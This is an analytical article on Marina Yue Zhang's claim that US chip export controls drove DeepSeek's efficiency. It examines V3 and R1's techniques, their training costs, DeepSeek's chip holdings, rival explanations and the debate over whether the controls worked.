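# Marina Yue Zhang on DeepSeek and efficiency in Chinese AI

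## Zhang's argument and where it was made

Marina Yue Zhang is an associate professor at the Australia-China Relations Institute (ACRI) of the University of Technology Sydney, where she studies innovation in Chinese industry. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese laboratory, released an artificial intelligence model that rivalled some of the best American ones at a reported fraction of the cost. By then the United States had been trying for more than two years to keep advanced AI chips out of China. In press comments, and in an article with a colleague, Zhang argued that these restrictions had pushed DeepSeek to do more with less. She saw its success as a reason to doubt both the restrictions and the habit of treating Chinese firms as imitators. She has since revised part of that judgment, writing in August 2025 that the restrictions had slowed Chinese AI and in May 2026 that their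 results were mixed.

Zhang came to AI from the study of industries. Her UTS staff profile lists a first degree in biological sciences from Peking University, an MBA and a doctorate from the Australian National University, and earlier posts at Tsinghua, UNSW and Swinburne. She researches "latecomer catch-up", meaning how firms and countries that enter an industry after its leaders close the gap. Her cases include semiconductors, biopharmaceuticals and electric vehicles. The latest of her three books is *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine: Chaotic Order* (2022), written with Mark Dodgson and David Gann. Zhang (2025), a book chapter, covers US efforts to contain China's chip industry and the countermeasures of the Chinese state and Chinese companies. She was therefore familiar with the question of whether outside pressure holds a latecomer back or spurs it on. Her background is not in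 computer science, and her remarks on DeepSeek's engineering are an informed outsider's reading, not based on her own measurements.

The university founded ACRI in 2014 to research the Australia-China relationship. According to UTS:ACRI's *Annual Report 2025*, the university supplied 95 per cent of the institute's income that year, and the rest came from an Australian research academy, China Construction Bank and donors. ACRI states that outside funders do not shape its research and that it takes no institutional position, so the views below are Zhang's and, in one case, also her co-author's.

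### DeepSeek and the chip controls

The behaviour of an AI model depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers set them by training the model, which means running it over enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) at once. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power that the chips supply. Engineers measure a training run in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. A laboratory that wants a better model can use more compute or improve its algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same performance from less compute through better design and software. Much of the dispute over DeepSeek is about how far algorithmic efficiency can replace additional compute.

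WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces DeepSeek to High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded in 2015. High-Flyer trades on mathematical models and had for years been buying GPUs to analyse financial data. In 2023 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the fund's resources into a separate company to build artificial general intelligence. The new company started with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and took no money from China's technology giants. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that he could not have found a commercial reason for the venture if asked to. He staffed it largely with people who had just left China's top universities.

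The company released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a "reasoning" model, built on V3, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, and by DeepSeek's own account it beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and reasoning. Both are open-weight models: anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. (Zhang, like most journalists, says "open source".)

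Associated Press' *China's DeepSeek rolls out a long-anticipated update of its AI model* (2026) describes R1, rather than V3, as the release that took markets by surprise. The reaction came a week after R1's release, on Monday 27 January. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell about 17 per cent, and the company lost close to US$600 billion in market value, at that time the largest one-day loss for any company on a US exchange. Investors feared that if good models needed fewer chips, forecasts of chip sales were too high. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) recalls that Silicon Valley and Wall Street were shocked by a chatbot that had comparable scores on key benchmarks and cost far less. Gordon (2026) writes in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that V3 and R1 together "reset the entire conversation around AI".

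The US introduced its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, in stages. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began to require licences for chips above set levels of performance, which cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to keep it within the limits. For some months in 2023, a Chinese company could lawfully buy a chip not much worse than the best. In October 2023 the department changed the limits to cover the H800 too, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less processing power. Further rules in December 2024 and January 2025 came too late to have shaped V3 or R1, but Liang had already told 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, only the controls on advanced chips.

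### The texts

Zhang has never set out the whole argument in one place. It is spread across quotations in the press and short articles, and five texts matter most. She wrote one of the articles with Wanning Sun, ACRI's deputy director and a professor of media and communication.

- Late January 2025, comments to a magazine. WIRED quoted Zhang on DeepSeek's use of software to make up for hardware, on its openness, its long-term outlook and its young staff. The article was out by 27 January, when the magazine corrected a detail about DeepSeek's chips.
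- Late January 2025, comments to BBC News. Wang and da Silva, in *DeepSeek*, quoted Zhang on the effects of the US chip ban and on Chinese talent.
- 29 January 2025, *The Conversation*, a site where academics write for general readers. Sun and Zhang (2025) wrote jointly on R1 and the US-China rivalry while DeepSeek's app stood at the top of the Apple and Google stores. They also took up Chinese censorship and Australian research policy.
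- 15 August 2025, Zhang alone. In The Diplomat (2025), a magazine on Asian affairs, Zhang argued that power in AI was passing to whoever controls chips, data centres and the rules that govern them.
- 12 May 2026, Zhang alone, in ACRI's commentary series *Perspectives*. On the eve of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Zhang (2026) looked back on DeepSeek as part of a contest between two technological ecosystems. Some of the ideas came from an interview Zhang had given three days earlier to the Mandarin service of Radio France Internationale.

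Little of what Zhang publishes is about DeepSeek. The UTS:ACRI report lists about thirty commentary pieces under her name in 2025, on subjects from rare earths to digital currencies, and only the joint article of 29 January has DeepSeek in its title. A piece on Liang in *Crikey* six days later is by Sun alone. Zhang's article of 16 May 2025 for *The Diplomat*, which UTS (2025) republished, mentions DeepSeek in passing as a model "developed on a shoestring budget" that shocked Washington. The article is mainly about how the AI race is hardening into two blocs, after a US warning against using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world and new American chip deals in the Gulf.

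In the one academic study behind this commentary, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped international collaboration in AI research from 2000 to 2025 across 1.4 million publications. They found that China publishes more, while the United States still has more structural influence in the collaboration network. They date a phase of "strategic bifurcation" from 2022, the year of the first major chip controls. The study supports Zhang's general picture of a divided field, but it covers only co-authorship, so it doesn't support any particular claim about how DeepSeek trained its models.

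In 2026 Zhang turned towards machines and ownership. In January Zhang (2026) examined Meta's attempt to buy Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore, and argued that regulators now look to where engineers wrote the code. In *The Conversation* in February, Zhang (2026) treated the humanoid robots in Chinese television's new year gala as an industrial signal, and described China's strategy as one of "engineering efficiency" and industrial scale. In a longer piece in March, Zhang (2026) contrasted Chinese "AI in steel" with American "AI in the cloud", while conceding that Chinese robotics still depends heavily on Nvidia's software and hardware. In April Zhang told Associated Press that DeepSeek's V4 was a "pivotal milestone" and showed that a Chinese model could run outside Nvidia's ecosystem, since Huawei's chips support it. Writing for the Lowy Institute in Sydney in August,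 Zhang (2026) connected robots and ownership by highlighting DeepSeek's US$20.8 million investment in the robot maker Unitree. Zhang still wrote about efficiency in these pieces, but more in relation to factories and supply chains than to algorithms.

### The argument in five claims

Put in order, the argument of January 2025 runs like this:

1. US export controls made advanced chips scarce for Chinese AI companies.
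2. Scarcity pushed DeepSeek to get more out of the chips it had, through software and design.
3. Open methods and researchers trained in China helped it to do so.
4. The controls are therefore of doubtful effect.
5. The picture of Chinese companies as imitators is wrong.

The first two claims give causes, the third adds conditions that helped, and the last two are conclusions. The claims do not all appear in the same places.

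| Claim | Zhang's comments to WIRED | Zhang's comments to Wang and da Silva | Sun and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scarce chips | US "choke points" in hardware and software | Restrictions "pose challenges" | DeepSeek got round the limits with stockpiled chips |
| 2. Efficiency | Explicit, but with no cause given | Explicit, with the ban as the cause | Only a mention of low reported cost |
| 3. Openness and talent | Both | Talent | Both |
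| 4. Doubtful controls | No verdict | Restrictions also "spurred creativity and resilience" | Explicit, as a question |
| 5. Not imitators | Hinted at: long-term technology before quick sales | Hinted at: Western observers missed a new generation | Explicit |

Zhang explicitly draws the causal link between the first claim and the second only in a short remark to the BBC, that the ban "forced Chinese companies like DeepSeek to innovate"; "do more with less" is the reporters' paraphrase. Zhang told WIRED that DeepSeek had concentrated on "software-driven resource optimization", unlike many Chinese AI firms that rely heavily on advanced hardware. This contrast is a little awkward for the causal claim, because the same controls applied to those other firms. If only DeepSeek pursued efficiency, something besides scarcity must have set it apart. Zhang's third claim suggests possible factors, and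 the hedge fund's money is another. WIRED does state that the controls drove DeepSeek to more efficient methods, but it doesn't attribute this to Zhang, and it relies on Wendy Chang, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, for the engineering.

The version of the argument in *The Conversation* is rather different. Sun and Zhang discuss R1 but do not name V3, the model it is built on, whose design accounts for most of the savings. They repeat nearly word for word what Zhang had told WIRED about openness, including the phrase "pooling collective expertise and fostering collaborative innovation", but leave out the sentence about software. The three January texts therefore repeat one argument within about a week, and their agreement shouldn't count as corroboration.

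The joint article adds that DeepSeek was able to "evade" the restrictions by stockpiling Nvidia's downgraded chips before Washington banned them. ("Evade" is a loose word, since the purchases were legal at the time.) This supports the fourth claim for a different reason. If the controls made DeepSeek more inventive, they backfired, and tightening them might make matters worse for Washington. But if DeepSeek succeeded because it had bought enough chips in time, the controls came too late, and earlier or stricter ones might have worked. Both explanations could be partly true, but the more the stockpile accounts for DeepSeek's success, the less scarcity does. Neither Zhang nor Sun addressed this tension at the time.

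The fourth claim is also milder than its reputation suggests. In the January comments Zhang does not say that the controls had failed, and the strongest wording in the joint article is "raises questions over the effectiveness" of US efforts. Others were already suspicious of the claim that the controls had failed. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a former Pentagon AI official, told Wang and da Silva that DeepSeek had deliberately chosen the day of Trump's inauguration as its release date. He thought the Chinese government wanted everyone to believe that export controls do not work.

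The joint article's evidence for the fifth claim is weak. It consists of a remark by Liang that his company was entering the Americans' game as an innovator, and the fact that neither he nor his research staff had studied abroad. Chang's comment to WIRED is more useful. Chang said that many of DeepSeek's techniques were not new ideas, but that combining them successfully into a leading model was a remarkable feat. That is enough to refute a charge of mere copying, though it doesn't establish how much DeepSeek invented.

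In later texts, Zhang keeps the first claim but softens the second. Zhang had used the word "forced" in January 2025, but wrote in May 2026 that DeepSeek had shown Chinese firms could still make highly capable models "despite severe restrictions on access to advanced chips". Zhang still presents pressure from Washington as a spur in the 2026 essay, but says it speeds up China's effort to build its own chips.

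## Did chip scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

Zhang told the BBC that the US chip ban "forced Chinese companies like DeepSeek to innovate". That holds only if DeepSeek was short of chips and became more efficient because of the shortage. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made much the same argument on 29 January. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller were more cautious. In an analysis excerpted in *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they wrote that limits on compute "likely catalysed some of these innovations". DeepSeek's technical papers allow a closer test, because they describe what each technique saves and often why the engineers wanted it.

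### How V3 and R1 save resources

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of them. According to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 small sub-networks, called "experts", plus one more that processes every token. A routing step scores the 256 experts for each token and picks the top eight. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Older designs discourage this with a penalty during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted the experts' routing scores, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.

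DeepSeek's models also save memory. To produce a new token, a model refers back to all the earlier ones, and it stores two sets of numbers (keys and values) for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In a long conversation this store takes up a great deal of memory. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, compresses both sets into one much shorter list. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper about hardware by DeepSeek's engineers, puts V3's store at about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. This mainly makes inference cheaper.

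V3 also does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. This risks larger rounding errors, because one unusually large value makes the scale coarser for all the numbers that share it. DeepSeek's engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and regularly moved partial sums into more precise 32-bit storage. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of that in a 16-bit run.

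The last group of techniques deals with traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to its experts and back. Without these techniques, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. A scheduling algorithm called DualPipe pairs pieces of work so a chip can calculate on one while the data for another is in transit. The engineers also restricted each token to experts in at most four servers.

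R1 needed far less compute than V3 because it started from V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training it mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program checks them by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. The standard method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to judge the answers, but group scoring does not.

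The first version, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition, with no worked examples to imitate. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team started with a few thousand readable examples, then later added about 800,000 more samples and another round of reinforcement learning.

### What the training cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks the training run into 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final stage. The cost estimate is then a single multiplication:

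2.788 million GPU-hours × US$2 = US$5.576 million

The US$2 is an assumed rental price for an H800. DeepSeek's engineers state that the US$6 million total leaves out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the machines. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about US$1.6 billion in total. They compared the US$6 million headline to quoting the price of one part from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

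The cost of R1 became public in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Guo and colleagues report 147,000 GPU-hours, or US$294,000 at the same rental price, so V3 and R1 together cost about US$5.87 million. The total excludes trial runs with a smaller model on A100 chips. In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the first version of the paper because the figure would have revealed a larger stock of chips. The published figure is only about a twentieth of V3's, which doesn't support their suspicion, though DeepSeek is the only source for it.

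Much of the astonishment in January 2025 came from a bad comparison. Wang and da Silva set DeepSeek's model against "the billions US firms have spent on AI", which compares one training run with the budgets of whole companies. A single American model is a better comparison. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that month that its Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of a *Nature* news report, noted that DeepSeek's total is still substantially less than that.

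### Where the tenfold saving comes from

WIRED reported, citing the research institute Epoch AI, that V3 needed one-tenth of the computing power of Llama 3.1. A standard approximation, set out for example in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, makes this easy to check. Training compute is about six operations for each parameter and each training token, and for a mixture-of-experts model only the active parameters count. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

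6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the 405-billion-parameter model. V3 used 8.6 per cent as many, or about a twelfth. Zhao and colleagues put V3's compute per token slightly higher, at 250 billion operations, which makes the ratio almost exactly a tenth, so WIRED's figure is sound.

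DeepSeek's numbers are also consistent with each other. Zhao and colleagues report that the 2,048 GPUs processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which matches the published total. Outsiders can't verify the number of tokens, but if DeepSeek had falsified one figure, it would have had to change several others to match.

Meta's compute budget implies that Llama trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, only slightly more than V3. Nearly all of the tenfold saving in computation must therefore come from mixture-of-experts, which gives V3 37 billion active parameters against Llama's 405 billion, a factor of eleven. Eight-bit arithmetic speeds up operations and DualPipe keeps the chips busy, but neither reduces the number of operations. The size of the saving also depends partly on the choice of Llama for comparison, since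 Meta had deliberately kept to a standard dense design and relied on better data and larger scale.

### Which techniques answer the export controls

The H800 matches the H100 in processing power for AI training, but Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips inside a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. A technique that compensates for the slower links should reduce the traffic on them.

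| Technique | What it saves | Connection with the H800's slower links |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Operations per token | None, and it adds traffic |
| Latent attention | Memory, mostly in inference | None |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and memory, some traffic | Slight |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Partial |
| Four-server limit | Traffic between servers | Partial |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic inside a server | Direct |

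Only the last row is a clear case. Tensor parallelism splits a calculation among several chips, which must exchange results constantly. Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided it in training because of the H800's limited links, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* adds that carefully reducing memory use made this possible.

The two partial cases, the four-server limit and DualPipe, are harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues present the four-server limit as an adaptation to the H800, but it reduces traffic between servers, while the export controls slowed the links within them. The gap between those two speeds would be wider on H100s, so the limit would probably be at least as useful there. DualPipe hides slow communication of any kind, and DeepSeek says it is more efficient than earlier methods even where communication is light.

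Any lab would want the other techniques to save money. Patel and colleagues write that leading American labs had been training in 8 bits for some time, though Zhao and colleagues know of no large open model that did so before V3. Mixture-of-experts suits the H800 badly, because it reduces arithmetic, which the chip does at full speed, and adds communication between chips, which the H800 does slowly. An engineer designing only for the H800 would have had a reason to avoid it.

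The chip's particular weakness therefore explains little of V3's efficiency. A general chip shortage could explain more, because a lab that can't get more chips has a strong reason to do less arithmetic per token.

### How scarce were the chips?

The best evidence for a shortage is in the hardware paper, where Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000. They don't name the policy, but the US export controls are the obvious candidate. This fits Liang's complaint that the problem was chips and never money.

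DeepSeek's total holdings are much less certain. High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any controls, and Wang and da Silva cite estimates of up to 50,000. Patel and colleagues believe DeepSeek also had access to about 50,000 newer Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so would mostly be H20s, which are much weaker for training, and some may only have been on order. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips, spread them over several sites and use them for trading as well as AI. The H100s are the most contentious part of the estimate because no Chinese company could buy them legally. Nvidia has said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

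If the estimate of 10,000 H800s is right, V3's whole training run used about 3 per cent of those chips' annual capacity. Other details suggest that DeepSeek's researchers did not feel short of computing power. WIRED describes them as free to use ample computing resources on unorthodox projects, and Patel and colleagues mention job advertisements that promised unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs.

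These accounts can both be true. DeepSeek probably had plenty of compute for experiments, including the many failures that come before a good design, while the controls stopped it from building one very large cluster for a final run. DeepSeek did face scarcity, but a milder kind than "do more with less" suggests.

### Rival explanations

The most direct challenge to Zhang's claim comes from Amodei, who wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. Amodei reasoned that costs were falling everywhere, and estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have been three to four times cheaper to train by the end of 2024. Amodei judged V3 worse than those models by a factor of about two, so a cost eight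 times lower would have been "totally normal".

Amodei has a commercial interest in the question because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. His essay also calls for stricter controls, a case that would be weaker if controls made Chinese labs more inventive. His numbers are uncertain too. The fourfold annual rate and the factor of two are both guesses. His own team's published estimate in 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, which would make the expected saving only a little over threefold, although that rate leaves out improvements in hardware and in how efficiently models run on it. The result also depends on which rival model is used for comparison. Llama 3.1 appeared only five months before V3, and in that time a fourfold annual trend gives less than a twofold saving, far short of the actual tenfold.

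Still, the general point is hard to dismiss. Patel and colleagues, who don't sell a model, also put the yearly gain at about fourfold. They add that Google, which had no shortage of chips, had released a reasoning model a month before R1 at a lower price. A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a lower training cost, though, because Google can afford to subsidise its models. Patel and colleagues also credit DeepSeek with being the first to reach V3's combination of cost and capability, and a general trend can't explain why it was DeepSeek rather than another lab.

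High-Flyer's experience might explain DeepSeek's efficiency. Zhao and colleagues describe V3 as building on the "tradition" of Fire-Flyer, the hedge fund's own computing system, which they call cost-effective. The fund had run experiments on thousands of GPUs before it bought the A100s in 2021. Its engineers were already learning to run large clusters before the first controls of October 2022, so scarcity can't have been the reason they started. DeepSeek also runs most of its own data centres, so it controls the network as well as the model. This explanation seems the strongest of the rivals because it accounts for DeepSeek's lead over other Chinese labs, which the controls alone do not explain.

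A less flattering explanation is that DeepSeek learned from its competitors' models. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, can replace much expensive work. Press reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had done this for R1, and Patel and colleagues also believed that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI's models. During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the paper, Guo and colleagues add that V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly.

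DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can settle the matter. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, told *Nature*, in the report that Scientific American reprinted, that he couldn't be completely sure. But he said other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest the method works well enough without OpenAI's outputs. Distillation could explain only part of the efficiency. It might help a model learn more from each token, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations per token, which is the source of the tenfold saving over Llama.

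### Do other Chinese labs show the same pattern?

If scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's efficiency, the labs with the fewest chips should economise the most, and DeepSeek should become less frugal when it gets more of them. If High-Flyer's experience mattered more, its internal records should show the same frugal habits before the US export controls of October 2022. Records of designs that DeepSeek's engineers rejected for lack of chips would support Zhang's argument most directly, but none are public.

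Other Chinese companies offer a rough test, because they faced the same controls. The limited evidence does not favour Zhang. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from the same year as V3, has about a ninth as many parameters, but by Zhao and colleagues' figures it needs 394 billion operations per token, against V3's 250 billion. *UberWeb* lists Alibaba's later Qwen3 8B as trained on 36 trillion tokens, against 15 trillion for Meta's model of the same size. That training took about half as much compute as V3's, for a far smaller model. Long training makes a small model more capable and so saves compute at inference, but a company desperate for training chips would be unlikely to choose it.

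Alibaba may simply have had more chips than DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, along with Google, xAI and Meta, among the companies with clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of processors. If so, the controls did not make chips equally scarce for everyone in China, and DeepSeek was short of chips partly because it was a small company. Companies that were short of chips did not necessarily become more efficient, either. According to WIRED, most Chinese firms responded to the controls by building applications instead of their own models.

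## What DeepSeek shows about US export controls

Scarcity explains only part of DeepSeek's efficiency, but that doesn't settle whether the export controls were good policy. Whether they "work" is three separate questions: whether they stopped Chinese companies from building strong models, whether they slowed those companies down, and whether they sped up China's effort to make its own chips. The answers can differ, and people who call the controls a failure have often answered only one.

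### How Zhang's view changed

In January 2025 the issue was whether the controls had stopped China's progress in AI. The university's newsroom published Sun and Zhang's joint article as *DeepSeek challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies* (2025). According to the summary line above it, the launch "raises questions over the effectiveness" of US attempts to "stifle" Chinese AI. An editor may have written that line, so the wording may not be Zhang's. R1 was good evidence that the controls had not stifled Chinese AI, but it couldn't show whether Chinese labs would have been further ahead without them.

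By August, Zhang, now writing alone, had turned to how the controls affected the speed of China's AI development. She wrote in The Diplomat that they had "slowed China's training pipelines" and were "biting". OpenAI had just released GPT-5, while R2, the expected successor to R1, had not appeared. She wrote that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had returned to Nvidia's for training while keeping Huawei's largely for inference. She called this "an awkward compromise that underscores US leverage". She predicted that the controls would, over time, push Beijing towards self-reliance.

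In May 2026 Zhang called the results of US export controls "mixed". She said the controls had raised costs for Chinese firms and limited their access to the best hardware, but had also "accelerated Beijing's efforts to develop domestic alternatives".

These three statements are consistent because each focuses on a different question. The main change is that Zhang now sees substantial harm to Chinese firms, whereas in January 2025 she told the BBC only that the restrictions "pose challenges".

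### The case for the controls

Within weeks, two American think tanks responded to early claims that the controls had failed. RAND published *DeepSeek's Lesson*, by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in February 2025, and CSIS published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* in March. Both papers argue that DeepSeek benefited from a badly drafted first export-control rule.

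The October 2022 rule set limits on processing power and on the speed of links between chips. US officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. According to CSIS, they did not realise that Nvidia could modify finished chips. The company blew tiny electrical fuses on the A100 to slow its links without reducing its processing power, then sold it legally as the A800. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than US$9 billion in sales to China over roughly that year, though not all of them were of AI chips.

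DeepSeek trained V3 on chips from this window. RAND argues that if the rule had worked, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than the H100. At that rate, V3's 54-day training run would have taken about a year on the same number of chips, or needed nearly 14,000 H20s to finish in 54 days. Either would have been a serious setback, but a company with enough money might still have gone ahead.

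The think tanks also argue that controls take time to work. Chips bought before a ban keep working for years, and the gap widens only as American companies install newer generations. CSIS expects the main effect to come when training runs are ten or a hundred times larger. The argument is reasonable, but it makes the policy hard to judge, since its defenders can always say that the decisive effect is still a few years away.

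Their argument about efficiency is harder to answer. By RAND's figures, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for 12 years. A lab can use such a gain to match an existing model with fewer chips, or to build a better model with the chips it has. V3 trained on 2,048 GPUs, while CSIS puts xAI's largest cluster in early 2025 at 200,000. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs can use them too. If both sides become twice as efficient, the ratio of their effective computing power stays the same. DeepSeek's small training run therefore doesn't show that large numbers of chips no longer matter.

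That argument supports the controls as a way to keep a lead. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about what Chinese models can do in absolute terms, because each gain in efficiency also reduces the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the controls are meant to preserve a lead or to limit what Chinese models can do.

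Both think tanks also cite Liang, who had named the chip embargo as his company's main problem. CSIS adds his remark that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and attributes this to the H800. That seems doubtful at the upper end, since the H800 matches the H100 in processing power. CSIS also points to early 2025, when DeepSeek suffered widespread outages and stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity far more likely. CSIS was probably right, though any small company whose app reached the top of the charts in a week might have had the same trouble.

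Both think tanks defend the controls, but like Zhang, neither believes they can keep strong models out of Chinese hands. CSIS writes that the controls "can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them".

### The case that they backfired

Brookings suggested in January 2025 that the controls might be speeding up China's AI progress. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, went further, saying the US had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. CSIS replied that every leading lab was already pursuing efficiency, and suggested that with unrestricted chips China might already be ahead. Comparing China's progress with and without the controls is the right test, but nobody can run it. CSIS's more concrete point was that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so each one it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American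 one.

The argument that export controls backfire is more convincing for hardware than for algorithms. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a guaranteed market and a reason to invest. It recommends selling China good chips, but not the best ones.

Charles Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, describes a loop:

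1. Controls reduce the supply of foreign chips.
2. Chinese firms come to depend more on domestic computing power, which the state subsidises.
3. This dependence gives them a stronger reason to follow the state's priorities.
4. To meet those priorities they acquire capabilities by every available route, including distillation from American models, and Washington responds with tighter controls.

A development zone in Beijing refunds 40 per cent of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 per cent if it doesn't. In Hangzhou the rates are 30 and 20 per cent.

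Charles Sun also says the loop would break if Chinese firms could not train competitive models on the chips available at home. In that case, dependence would lead to failure. In May 2026 he judged that this had not happened.

### What V4 ran on

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhang wrote in May that V4 might be even more significant than the earlier models, because it tied Chinese chips more closely to Chinese AI. But optimising a model for a chip does not mean the model was trained on it.

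Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, distinguishes pre-training, the long first run in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Post-training mostly consists of running the model repeatedly to produce and score answers, so it resembles inference. Reuters reported that some of V4's training ran on Ascend chips, but Huawei did not specify the stage. Cunningham finds no proof that V4's pre-training took place on Huawei hardware, and thinks DeepSeek still keeps Nvidia chips for its most important runs. The division of labour that Zhang described in August 2025 may therefore have changed less than the publicity around V4 suggests.

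Liang gave more detail in July 2026, when he answered investors' questions in private for about four hours. A transcript soon circulated online. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the transcript is genuine, though it may not be accurate in every line. According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips.

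Cunningham estimates that this four-to-one ratio holds for inference, where one Nvidia GB300 does the work of roughly three to five Ascend chips. Inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data through its memory. Training needs more arithmetic and constant communication across the cluster, and the ratio rises to between eight and ten. DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips would therefore be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's for training.

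They go much further in serving users. Cunningham calculates that such a fleet, running mostly the smaller V4 Flash model, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. Demand from DeepSeek's paying customers is about 3 to 10 trillion. These figures are modelled, and the demand figure excludes the free chatbot, but they suggest that Chinese hardware has relieved much of the shortage behind the 2025 outages.

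DeepSeek's training seems to have slowed. Seven months passed between V2 and V3, but 16 between V3 and the V4 preview, with smaller updates in between. A more ambitious model could account for some of the delay. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek still named compute as a constraint in its December 2025 technical paper on V3.2.

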